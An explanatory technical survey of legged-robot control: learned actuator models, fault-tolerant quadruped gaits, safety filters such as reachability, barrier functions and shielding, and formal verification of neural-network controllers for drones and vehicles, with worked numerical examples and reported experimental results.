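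In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026), a policy adjusts the gait and footholds of a four-legged robot whose conventional controller can already trot by itself. Across a range of simulated pushes, average survival rose from 50% to 77%. A controller that works without the policy helps with safety assurance because engineers can test it separately and keep it as a fallback.

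### Motors, friction and the shape of the ground

A legged robot's policy can fail on the real machine because the simulated motors respond too perfectly. The joints of the robot ANYmal contain springs, and its firmware and electronics add delays between a command and the resulting torque. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses a small neural network instead of equations to model how commands produce torque. The network predicts a joint's torque from the joint's speed and its distance from the commanded position, both now and at two moments in the previous 0.02 s.

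The team needed less than four minutes of data from the real robot. On held-out data, the network's average error was 0.74 Nm, compared with 3.55 Nm for a model that assumed instant, perfect motors. Policies trained with the perfect-motor model fell before completing a single step on the real robot, as did policies trained with a detailed hand-made model that the team had spent more than a week tuning.

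With the learned motor model, ANYmal reached 1.5 m/s, close to the 1.58 m/s in simulation and 25% above its previous record. It also got up from all nine fallen positions the team tried. The paper reports no trials on rough ground. When the trained policies moved the legs, the motor model's error rose to 0.97 Nm, presumably because these movements differed from those in the training data.

Better motor models don't solve the problem of simulating contact. Before using the real humanoid, Jeon and colleagues ran their controllers in a second simulator with more accurate contact physics and saw significant differences, even for MPC alone. MPC alone has no trained network, so learning can't explain that discrepancy.

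Friction is especially difficult because cameras cannot measure it directly, and it may become apparent only when a foot slips. Domain randomisation prepares a policy for a range of surfaces, but Zhou and colleagues note that it makes the policy conservative. Their method instead learns the model error while the robot walks.

Errors in a robot's map of the ground matter most where footholds are scarce. When Jenelten and colleagues shifted the height map in simulation, the success rate on rough terrain held steady for shifts below 10 cm, then declined steadily with larger shifts. The shifts made no difference on flat ground.

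### Walking after a motor fails

A broken motor changes how the robot can move, so a model predictive controller with a fixed trot would keep planning to put weight on the disabled leg until someone changed its model and gait schedule. Policies can learn to limp, but limping on three legs and dragging the body with two are very different skills.

*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) describes a design without MPC. Its policy has a separate part, called an expert, trained for each of four conditions: no failure, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg and two failed hind legs. Another network diagnoses the failure from the recent motion of the joints and body, and the software activates the matching expert.

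In simulation, the experts collected more reward than a single network, especially with both hind legs disabled. But reward combines speed, posture, energy use and other terms, so these results don't show how often the robot fell or stopped moving.

The team also tested a real Unitree Go2. It crossed rocky ground both with all its legs working and with one hind leg disabled. With both hind legs disabled, it dragged itself across flat ground. These tests show that the skills transfer to the real robot, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials or the success rate.

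Choosing exactly one expert is efficient, but it makes the diagnosis a weak point, because a wrong diagnosis activates an expert trained for a different body. Turrisi and colleagues don't report how often the detector is wrong or how long it takes. On the real robot, they switched off whole legs, which is a more clear-cut failure than a motor that weakens gradually or a joint that jams. Each added condition leaves less training data for every expert, unless the team simulates more robots.

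### Safer, or easier to train and inspect?

There is a good case that MPC makes training easier. It gave the humanoid a recognisable walk with simple rewards, though each round of training took much longer. It also gives engineers settings they can understand and adjust later, such as swing height.

The evidence on safety is more limited, and the best of it comes from the ANYmal robot. Its planner prevented failures that RL alone did not when the robot could detect the hazard, as with gaps and stepping stones. When the map was wrong, the learned policy prevented failure by departing from the plan. A hybrid can therefore be safer than either part alone, but in the second case the benefit came from the learned policy, which has no explicit constraints.

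None of these designs guarantees that the robot will stay upright. A car's MPC can require every plan to end with the car stopped, but a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall. A comparable guarantee for a legged robot would require every plan to end in a state from which it could certainly keep its balance. Jeon and colleagues place no bounds on the body's height, attitude or speed in their MPC. Patrizi and colleagues use the cost function to encourage a stable posture at the end of the plan, but they don't require one. Frey and colleagues call verifying and certifying legged controllers an open problem, partly because it is hard to define safe states when the robot observes only part of its situation.

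Successful hardware trials don't fill this gap, because such results "do not replace feasibility or stability analysis" (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*). A designer could add a runtime filter, as some groups have done for quadrupeds, to check the combined torques after the policy has changed them. The filter would restore the explicit force limits, but it would still need a friction value before the foot touches the ground.

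## Safety filters on four-legged robots

A walking policy that succeeds in a thousand trials can still steer the robot into a wall on the next one. A safety filter, which passes safe commands and changes unsafe ones, lets engineers use such a policy without proving anything about it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, divides a filter into a monitor that evaluates commands and an intervention mechanism that replaces unsafe ones. Engineers have to show only that these two parts work, and they don't have to show it again when they retrain the policy. Waymo's robotaxis use a validation layer for a similar purpose.

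### The safety value

A filter needs a measure of how close the robot is to failure. Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, with zero or less meaning a collision. The present margin is not enough, because a robot 1 m from a wall may be moving too fast to stop. The safety value looks ahead:

V(x) = max_u min_d min_{t≥0} ℓ(x(t))

This is the worst future margin if the robot acts as well as possible and the disturbances d are as harmful as possible. The disturbances represent pushes, slips and errors in the model, within limits that the designer chooses. If V is positive, the robot has a way to avoid failure whatever happens within those limits. The switching rule is

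u = u_task if V(x) > 0, and u = u_safe otherwise

where u_task is the planner's command and u_safe is a command that keeps V from falling below zero. Many filters choose the safe command closest to u_task.

A robot moving straight towards a wall at 3 m/s, able to brake at 3 m/s² but not turn, needs 3²/(2 × 3) = 1.5 m to stop. Its safety value is D − v²/(2a), where D is its distance from the wall, v its speed and a its braking deceleration, so at 2 m the value is 0.5 m. If disturbances can reduce its braking to 2 m/s², it may need 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 m to stop. The value at 2 m is then −0.25 m, which means the robot is already too close to the wall to guarantee a stop.

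As with the car on the slippery road, the result depends on the braking deceleration the filter assumes. If the filter assumes 3 m/s² but the floor allows only 2 m/s², the robot hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s. If it assumes 2 m/s² on a floor that allows 3 m/s², the robot brakes 75 cm earlier than necessary.

### Four designs

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates V itself. In discrete time, the value satisfies

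V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }

The value V of a state is therefore the lower of its present margin ℓ and the value of the best next state the robot can guarantee. The computer starts with V = ℓ and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. This gives the largest possible safe set, so the filter intervenes as late as it safely can. But the computer normally stores V on a grid. With ten grid points per variable, a system with three variables needs 1,000 cells, and a legged robot with 36, a realistic count, needs 10³⁶, which is too many to store.

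A control barrier function b(x) replaces V with a formula that the designer proposes. States with b ≥ 0 form the safe set, and the filter finds the command closest to u_task that satisfies

ḃ ≥ −αb

where ḃ is the rate of change of b and α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly. For the wall, b = D − v²/(2a) works, and the condition requires braking of at least a(1 − αb/v). With a = 3 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the robot moving at 3 m/s must start braking gently at 4.5 m. If it still moves at 3 m/s when it is 2 m away, it must brake at 2.5 m/s², and at 1.5 m it must brake fully.

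A valid b is hard to find. If the designer ignores the robot's limited braking and uses b = D with α = 5, the filter allows the robot to travel at 3 m/s until it is 0.6 m from the wall, although it needs 1.5 m to stop. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that even a valid function often covers only part of the largest safe set.

Predictive filters simulate the consequences of a command and look for a safe plan that begins with it, rather than storing a value function. If they find none, they search for a similar command that has one. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applied this idea to racing, where an overly conservative filter reduces speed. A predictive filter can account for a new obstacle at once, but it has to solve an optimisation problem while the machine moves. As with MPC, its plans must also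 end in a safe state for its guarantee to extend beyond the horizon.

Shielding uses a backup policy, such as braking to a stop. The filter simulates one step of the task policy followed by the backup. If the robot would still stop safely, the task policy may act. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. With a check every 0.1 s, another step at 3 m/s would take the robot from 1.7 m to 1.4 m from the wall. It needs 1.5 m to stop, so the shield brakes now. The previous check already showed that the robot can stop from 1.7 m.

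This takes much less computation than finding the best possible action, but the shield can only be as permissive as its backup allows. If the backup can only brake, the shield stops a robot that could easily have turned aside. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) therefore compares these designs by the set of states in which each one lets the task policy act unchanged.

### One filter for several controllers

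In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to build a safety filter for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. They wanted the filter to work with unfamiliar controllers and environments, so they modelled the robot as just a position and a heading. The filter changes only the robot's forward speed and turning rate, while a separate walking controller moves the legs, so the filter can prevent collisions but not falls.

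In this simplified model, the robot changes speed instantly, so the real robot's delay in slowing down counts as a disturbance, as do slips. The software estimates the disturbance limits by comparing the robot's actual position after two seconds with the position the model predicted. When the difference grows, the filter intervenes sooner.

Lin and colleagues calculated V on a grid for 1,000 random arrangements of round obstacles, then trained a network to predict it from the robot's state, the disturbance limits and a LiDAR scan, which measures distances with a laser. They tested the network on arrangements it had not seen in training, and it overestimated V by more than 0.49 m in at most 1% of the sampled cases. To allow for overestimates, they made the filter intervene when the predicted value falls to 0.49 m instead of zero.

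The table shows collisions without and with the filter. Each simulation figure comes from 100 trials and each real-world figure from ten. The goal-seeking planner has no obstacle avoidance.

| Controller | Simulation | Real robot, normal floor | Real robot, oily patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile learned policy | 25% → 9% | 1 → 0 | 9 → 1 |
| Sampling planner, learned walking | 28% → 0% | 5 → 1 | 9 → 2 |
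| Goal-seeking planner, learned walking | 80% → 8% | 10 → 0 | 10 → 2 |
| Sampling planner, MPC walking | not reported | 5 → 0 | 10 → 1 |
| Goal-seeking planner, MPC walking | not reported | 10 → 0 | 10 → 3 |

On the real robot, the filter cut collisions from 31 to 1 in 50 trials on the normal floor and from 48 to 9 in 50 trials with the oily patch. These improvements are too large to be explained by chance. But nine collisions in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 31%, even if we treat the five controllers as one group.

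An older filter, designed specifically for the agile policy, did much worse on the oily patch, with eight collisions in ten trials. It could not estimate slipping. The new filter depended on its slip estimate. Without that estimate, the agile policy collided in 35% of simulated trials, compared with 25% with no filter. The difference could be chance, but the filter gave no protection.

Lin and colleagues attribute some of the remaining collisions to disturbances that exceeded the estimated limits or began before the estimate had adjusted. For example, a robot that starts to drift at 0.8 m/s is 40 cm off course after half a second, but averaged over the two-second comparison, the drift is only 0.2 m/s. The filter is therefore too permissive when the robot has just reached a slippery patch.

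### Moving the feet instead of the whole robot

A model that represents only the robot's position and heading can't predict whether a foot will land on a cable. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictive filter for this problem. A learned policy converts desired foot positions into joint movements, and the filter adjusts those positions without changing the policy.

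It first simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model of the robot. If it predicts no collision, the original foot positions go through. Otherwise it does the following:

1. It generates 512 variations of the planned footsteps and moves any target near an obstacle until it is at least 8 cm away.
2. It simulates all of them and takes a weighted average that favours good walking and few collisions, much as MPPI does.
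3. It repeats this twice more, moves any unsafe targets again and sends the first set of foot positions to the policy.

The filter plans three times a second, while the policy controls the joints 50 times a second.

In a simulated cluttered environment, the predictive filter reduced contact with obstacles to about 30 time steps per episode. Shirwatkar and colleagues also tested a control barrier function and a Hamilton-Jacobi filter, which both allowed more contact and changed the original plan more. But both modelled the robot as a unicycle, so the test mostly shows the value of modelling the legs, not that predictive filters are better in general.

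The filter's own plans contained far fewer violations than the robot's movements. Most of the contacts happened while a leg was swinging between two safe footholds, or when the policy took an unrequested extra step. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) reports a similar gap on a simulated two-legged robot, Digit. A filter meant to stop Digit's legs from crossing reduced a measure of violations by 77%. The violations disappeared in that trial only when the policy had also been trained to avoid crossing them.

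More computation could make Shield-Loco perform worse. With six rounds of optimisation instead of three, one version cut planned violations from 9.1 to 6.5 per episode, but time steps in contact rose from 28.6 to 45.8. Each plan took 0.64 s to compute instead of 0.26 s, and the robot had changed position by the time the plan was ready.

All runs on a real Unitree Go2 finished successfully, but Shirwatkar and colleagues don't report how many there were or how often the robot touched an obstacle. They write that the method "lacks theoretical guarantees of optimality or safety". The search may choose a poor plan, and a collision adds a large penalty to a plan's score but doesn't rule the plan out. If every plan it finds is bad, the published algorithm still sends one of them, and it has no emergency stop.

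### Jumping a gap

A safety filter that only prevents failure can do so by holding the robot in place. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a four-legged Go2 robot a policy that walks towards the far side of a 25 cm gap. Their filter had to turn the walk into a jump, then keep the robot safe after landing.

The first safety value measures whether the robot can stay safely on the far side of the gap indefinitely, and the second measures whether it can reach such a state without failing first. Landing off balance therefore counts as failure even if all four feet cross.

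The robot's state has 36 dimensions, too many for a grid, so they trained neural networks to estimate the values by reinforcement learning. One network controlled the robot while an opponent chose pushes to make it fail. Another learned Q(x, u, d), the value when the robot takes action u and disturbance d occurs. The filter uses it as a barrier function and picks the action closest to the walking policy's that satisfies

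min_d Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

The function β sets how fast the value may fall. With β(V) = 0.9V, for example, the value may fall by at most 10% in one step. The filter needs no equations of motion, because Q contains what the network has learned about the result of each action.

Oh and colleagues ran each filter for 1,000 simulated episodes, in which the trained opponent pushed the robot's body with up to 30 N.

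| What the filter requires | No failure | Crossed the gap | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Avoid failure and reach the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach the far side and stay safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The first two filters behaved roughly as specified. One kept the robot on the starting side, and the other got it across but let it fall afterwards. The choice of safety value mattered more here than how the filters intervened.

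The real Go2 also jumped the gap and landed safely, but Oh and colleagues give no success rate for the hardware and don't report pushing the robot in that test. *MAGICS* (2024), which used a related training method, provides stronger evidence about pushes on a real robot. Its filter kept a Go2 from falling for 25 seconds while a person tugged at it with a peak force above 120 N. However, that robot only had to stay upright, which is easier than jumping, and the person may not have pulled in the most harmful direction.

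### Why the proof does not cover the robot

The gap-jumping filter has a proof of safety that assumes exact values. If the robot starts with a positive value and each action keeps the next value positive under every permitted disturbance, the value never becomes negative and the robot never fails. The learned version only estimates the values, so the proof does not apply to it, and it failed in 13.1% of episodes. Some of those episodes may have begun in states from which no controller could succeed.

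In the wall example, a network that overestimates V by 0.3 m lets the robot continue until it is 1.2 m from the wall. The robot then hits the wall at 1.3 m/s, even with perfect brakes. The filter lets through unsafe actions that the network overrates and blocks safe ones that it underrates, so the mistakes that reach the motors are mostly dangerous. The same happens with a planner that exploits its model's errors.

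The trained opponent adds another error in the same direction. The proof requires the worst possible disturbance, but the filter uses the disturbance that the opponent network outputs. If the network fails to find a worse one, the action looks safer than it is. A poor opponent can never make the action look more dangerous than it is, provided Q is correct.

Learned values can be very accurate on small problems. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a filter on a braking problem with only two variables, position and speed, for which the exact answer could be calculated. The filter caused no violations from states where safety was possible. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, the same method kept the robot out of a protected area in all but about two of 4,096 walks (99.95%). When the simulator pushed the robot at the start, the success rate fell to 85.45%, though avoiding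 the area may have been impossible in some of the failed walks.

Oh and colleagues say that their guarantees don't automatically extend to learned values, and suggest a statistical correction like the one used on the Go1. This helps, but the resulting guarantee is weaker than the original proof. The Go1's 1% chance of an error above 0.49 m applies to each sampled state, so the chance of at least one such error over 100 independent samples would be 63%, although not every such error causes a collision. The 1% figure also applies only to surroundings like those in the sample, and Lin and colleagues warn that it may not hold in the real world. A stronger guarantee would require proving how the network behaves across a whole region of states.

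### Filters that are too cautious

A cautious filter can make a robot useless, which gives operators a reason to weaken the filter. When the Go1 ran the agile policy in simulation, its filter was active 59% of the time and reduced the robot's average speed from 2.1 to 1.2 m/s. In narrow real corridors, Lin and colleagues removed the 0.49 m correction and discarded LiDAR readings outside a 90° cone in front of the robot. The robot then made good progress, but it no longer had the margin that supported the statistical guarantee.

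Much of the caution has been attributed to the assumption that disturbances always act in the worst direction. Shielding has a different problem, because its backup policy ignores the task. If the shield stops a robot heading for a doorway, the task policy may send it the same way, and the shield will stop it again.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the automatic stop with a short search. When the task policy proposes an unsafe action, a planner looks five steps ahead for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward. The ordinary backup must still be able to stop safely from every state along the way. If the planner finds no such sequence, the shield uses that backup. The task policy also learns from the planner's choices, so it needs fewer corrections later.

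Across eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the new shield intervened 76% less often than the standard one. In one of the hardest tasks, the agent had to pass through openings in two rotating walls. The standard shield usually kept it outside the first wall, but with the planner the agent learned to reach the goal. However, the safety proof requires a perfect model without randomness, which legged robots don't have. Planning also took 0.4 s per step in unoptimised code, and a robot moving at 3 m/s travels 1.2 m in that time.

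The task policy can also be trained with the filter already in place, so that it learns which actions the filter allows. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if the filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones, a policy trained this way can earn as much reward in the long run as the best policy that obeys the same safety limits. The result doesn't apply to a filter with a wide margin, because such a filter blocks many safe actions.

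Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Turning Safety into Competence*, 2026) tested the idea with learned filters. Two simulated Go2 robots each tried to reach the other's end of a small field without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. The policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. When the team added the same filter to four other policies only after training, those policies were about as safe, avoiding violations in 84 to 92% of games, but won only 41 to 54%. These policies kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct.

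On a real Go2 playing against a person, the policy trained with the filter avoided violations in eight of ten attacks and nine of ten defences. The best unfiltered policy avoided them in six attacks and eight defences, but with only ten trials of each, the difference is too small to show which policy is safer. The team did not use the real robot to test policies whose filters were added after training, so the evidence that it is better to train with the filter than to add it later comes from simulation.

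The humanoid filter by Zhang and colleagues gives similar results. On a simulated car benchmark, the average reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when the policy trained without the filter's corrections. On the humanoid, the filtered policy earned 97% of an unfiltered policy's reward for walking. When no safe action remains, the filter chooses the action with the least predicted harm. For example, after a hard push towards a person, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from them.

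### When the filter sees the wrong world

A filter can fail even when its model of the robot's motion is accurate, because its data about the surroundings may be wrong. If the sensors place a wall 0.3 m too far away, the result is the same as overestimating V by 0.3 m.

The designer can add a margin for such errors, as in constraint tightening. If the robot may have only 2 m/s² of braking, its measured speed may be up to 0.3 m/s too low, and its measured distance may be up to 0.2 m too long, the required distance rises from 2.25 m to 3.3²/(2 × 2) + 0.2 = 2.9 m. *Physical AI* lists a filter's basic requirements, which include fresh state estimates with justified limits on their uncertainty. A margin doesn't help when the sensors miss an obstacle completely. The Go1's scanner measures distances in a single horizontal plane, so it may miss a low box.

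Sensor errors can also make a filter too cautious. The Go1 infers disturbances from its own position estimates, so an error in those estimates can look like a slippery floor. Lin and colleagues say that such false disturbances can leave the robot stalled among obstacles.

Several other experiments avoided much of this problem. Shield-Loco received the shapes and positions of all obstacles in advance, and in the game against a person, external base stations tracked both players. Zhang and colleagues used LiDAR on their real humanoid, but it scanned only ten times a second, so a person walking at 1.5 m/s would move 15 cm between scans. The team did not measure how delays or sensor noise affected safety.

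*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a safety filter that learns the safety value directly from a humanoid's camera and LiDAR data, and tests different combinations of sensors in simulation. The filter doesn't need a hand-made map of obstacles. But a misleading image can distort the safety value, and engineers have no separate obstacle map to check for the error.

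## Formal proofs about drones and other vehicles run by neural networks

Formal verification tries to establish in advance what a machine will do from every state in a chosen set, whereas a safety filter checks one command at a time while the machine is moving. Engineers can verify the neural network by itself or the closed loop, in which the network's command moves the vehicle and the vehicle's new state becomes the network's next input. Only a proof about the closed loop can rule out a crash, but such a proof is much harder to obtain.

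### The network alone and the closed loop

A proof about the network alone shows that every input in one set produces an output in another. For example, it might show that a car's network commands at least 6 m/s² of braking whenever the car is travelling at 20 m/s and an obstacle is less than 25 m ahead. The car can still hit the obstacle even if the proof is correct, because it needs 33 m to stop at 6 m/s². Whether it does also depends on what the network commanded earlier and how the car responded.

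The best-known problems of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. In the first attempts, some proofs took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. None of these proofs covers how the aircraft moves after receiving the advice.

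In the closed loop, the next state is x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))), where π is the policy. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines a typical task by a starting set, a goal set and an unsafe set. Every trajectory from the starting set must enter the goal set within T steps, and none may enter the unsafe set.

Computing the exact reachable set is usually impossible, so tools compute a larger set that certainly contains it. If the larger set stays clear of the unsafe set, so does the vehicle. If the sets overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the vehicle may be able to reach an unsafe state or the computed set may be too large.

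### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Most leading tools combine two techniques. Bound propagation calculates limits on a network's output for a box of inputs at once. Branch-and-bound splits the box into smaller ones wherever those limits are too loose. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, uses both.

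Many networks are built from the function ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which has a kink at zero. If y can lie anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, the tool encloses the function between two straight lines:

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The tool starts at the network's output, replaces each ReLU with one of its lines, and works backwards until it has a straight-line bound in terms of the inputs. The lowest value of such a bound over a box is easy to find, because it lies at a corner.

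The tiny network F(x) = 1 − x + ReLU(2x − 1) never falls below 0.5 for x from 0 to 1, but setting α = 0 does not prove that F is positive on this range. The lower line is then zero, so the bound is F(x) ≥ 1 − x, which falls to 0 at x = 1.

Splitting the range at x = 0.5 fixes this. In the left half, the ReLU is zero, so F(x) = 1 − x, which is at least 0.5. In the right half, the ReLU equals 2x − 1, so F(x) = x, which is also at least 0.5. Both halves pass, so the proof is complete. The tool could also have proved F(x) ≥ 0.5 without splitting by setting the slope α to 0.5.

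In practice, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, then tries to bound the whole box, and starts splitting only if both fail. It usually splits the variable that most affects the bound. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as the number of grid cells does in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

### How a correct bound becomes useless

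In a closed loop, small losses of precision at one step carry over to the next. Suppose a state x lies between 1 and 2, the controller commands u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. A tool that bounds the controller and the vehicle separately computes that u lies between −1 and −0.5. If it does not track how u depends on x, it has to allow for x = 1 together with u = −1, which can never happen.

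| Step | True range | Range if x and u are treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |

The true range halves at every step, while the computed range grows by 50%. After ten steps, the true range is about 0.001 wide and the computed one about 58. Every computed range is correct because it contains the true one, but if a wall stands at −0.5, after two steps the tool can no longer prove that the vehicle misses it.

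The remedy is to keep the formula x + u = 0.5x and bound 0.5x directly. Akinwande and colleagues' solver, CLIPPER, can do this over many steps by expressing each later state in terms of the starting state. Because this takes a lot of computation, CLIPPER normally uses plain boxes and switches to the more precise method only where a check fails.

Boxes also lose precision when the vehicle turns. A square turned by 45° needs an upright box at least 1.4 times as wide to hold it. If a tool redraws the box after each of ten such turns, the box ends up 32 times as wide as the original square. CORA, a rival tool, uses zonotopes, which are symmetrical, flat-sided shapes that can turn with the vehicle.

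### Twelve control problems

ARCH-COMP is a competition for tools that verify control systems. Its 2025 category for neural controllers contained nine systems and 12 tasks, on which Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools. Four of the specifications turned out to be false, so for those tasks the tools only had to compute reachable sets. CLIPPER handled ten of the 12 tasks, CORA eight and immrax seven. The table shows the eight tasks whose specifications hold and how long CLIPPER and CORA each took to prove them.

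| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart steadied by a rotating actuator | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | not settled |
| Navigation, ordinary network | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation, robust network | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | not settled | not settled |
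| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not settled | not settled |

None of the other tools settled the last two tasks either. CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation tasks, probably because the shapes it uses can rotate. The two navigation tasks use the same robot and obstacle, but one network was trained to resist small changes in its inputs. Both tools verified that network much faster than the other, so developers who want a proof can make verification easier through how they train the network.

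The quadrotor starts level, with its position and velocity known only to within a range, and has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 units, the same layout as MonoRace's. But MonoRace's fastest two laps took more than 8,000 commands, compared with 50 for this task.

Docking is probably difficult because of its specification, even though its four state variables and linear equations of motion make it look easier. The specification limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s, so even slightly loose bounds on its speed cross the limit.

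Most of the imprecision came from approximating the vehicle's physics, and little came from the network. CLIPPER can split either the vehicle's states or the network's neurons, but it never split a neuron in any of the 12 tasks. In the first pass, only seven of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's network had an input that could be either positive or negative.

### What happens between the steps

These results are for discrete time, although the competition poses its tasks in continuous time. Akinwande and colleagues divided time into steps of fixed length and assumed that the vehicle's state changes at a constant rate during each step. A proof about the vehicle's state at each step doesn't cover the moments between steps. A drone flying at 20 m/s with steps of 0.1 s moves 2 m per step, so it could pass through a thin wall without being inside it at any step.

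The length of the time step can determine whether a property is true. The cart in the second task moves as if on a spring, and its position must stay between −2 and 2. The published description gives a step of one second. If the cart starts at 0.65 with a velocity of −0.65, its next three positions are about 0, −1.3 and −2.6. The actuator can shift the third position by at most 0.3, so the cart leaves the permitted range whatever the network commands. A cart moving continuously would swing back before reaching −1.1. Five tools certified that the cart stays in range, so they presumably used a step shorter than one second.

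Akinwande and colleagues also had to adapt some of the rival tools, and they warn that performance in continuous time does not automatically carry over. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that current tools can't solve the original quadrotor task. However, no tool solved the docking task in the competition results that *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites.

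### A glider with eleven hidden neurons

Kessler and colleagues tried to verify a drone of their own instead of a standard benchmark. The drone is a glider a few centimetres long, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, and could carry weather or pollution sensors. It steers by shifting its centre of mass. Its neural network has hidden layers of six, four and one neurons, with 77 parameters in total, and learned to copy a conventional controller.

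CORA could not run with the full equations for lift, drag and the turning force on the wing because they contain too many nonlinear terms. It needs the equations' first and second derivatives, which had more terms than its programming environment supports. The team had to restrict the pitch angle and simplify the formula for the angle at which the air meets the wing.

Even then, the computed reachable set grew exponentially after a few steps unless the starting set was very small. The team divided the starting set into smaller pieces, computed a reachable set for each and combined the results.

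Kessler and colleagues wanted to prove that the glider, from any starting state, would eventually come close to its target path and stay there. No available tool could express this. Of the two tools they used, CORA handles the physics only for a limited time, and Marabou analyses networks but not differential equations. They settled for two weaker properties, one about the network alone and one about a short flight. Their proofs also describe a simplified two-dimensional glider without wind, although wind is supposed to carry these drones.

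### Proofs without a time limit

A reachable set covers a fixed number of steps. If the set at the last step lies inside the starting set, the same proof applies again from there, and the result holds indefinitely. A Lyapunov function can also remove the time limit, without requiring a sequence of reachable sets.

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that behaves like height in a bowl, with the goal state x* at the bottom. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, require that

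V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other state, and V(x(k+1)) ≤ (1 − ε)V(x(k))

throughout a region where V is at most some value ρ, with ε a small positive number. V then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. With ε = 0.1, less than 1% of the original value is left after 50 steps. Since V never rises, the vehicle can't leave the region, and it approaches the goal from every state in it. In the earlier example, where the state halves at each step, V(x) = |x| meets all three conditions.

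This proves stability, but not that the drone will avoid obstacles. A drone that reliably returns to its hovering point may still hit a pole on the way. To rule that out, the designer has to choose ρ so that the region contains no obstacle.

Finding V is the hard part, so Dai and colleagues trained it as a neural network together with the controller, and used a third network to model the vehicle's dynamics. All three networks are made of straight pieces joined at kinks, so a solver can check the conditions exactly. It gives each neuron a 0-or-1 variable that records which side of its kink the neuron is on, then searches for the state that violates a condition most. If no state violates either condition, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the team adds the violating states to the training data, retrains the controller and V, and checks again.

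Dai and colleagues applied the method to a pendulum and to quadrotors in two and three dimensions. They note that it doesn't work for a unicycle, which needs a less regular kind of controller than the method can produce.

The proof concerns the neural model of the quadrotor, and the real one will move slightly differently. Suppose the model's predicted next state is wrong by at most δ, and V changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. Then the real quadrotor satisfies only

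V(x(k+1)) ≤ (1 − ε)V(x(k)) + Lδ

With ε = 0.1, L = 1 and δ = 0.01, V is certain to fall only while it is above 0.1. Below that it can rise under the physical equations, even though it always falls under the neural model. The quadrotor would then stay near its hovering point without necessarily settling there. This weaker guarantee still depends on a reliable value for δ, which is hard to find both here and for planners that use neural models.

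### How far the tools have come

VNN-COMP 2026 included 80 problems about a Lyapunov function, V, for a two-dimensional quadrotor with six state variables. Each problem covers a ring-shaped set of states where V lies between two values. The time limit averaged less than half a minute per problem. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, proving 68 and refuting 12. NNV and PyRAT found some of the counterexamples but completed no proofs.

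This is fast enough for developers to recheck a controller every time they retrain it. But the proposers had replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network, partly to avoid the sines and cosines that make verification harder. The proofs therefore have the limitation just described.

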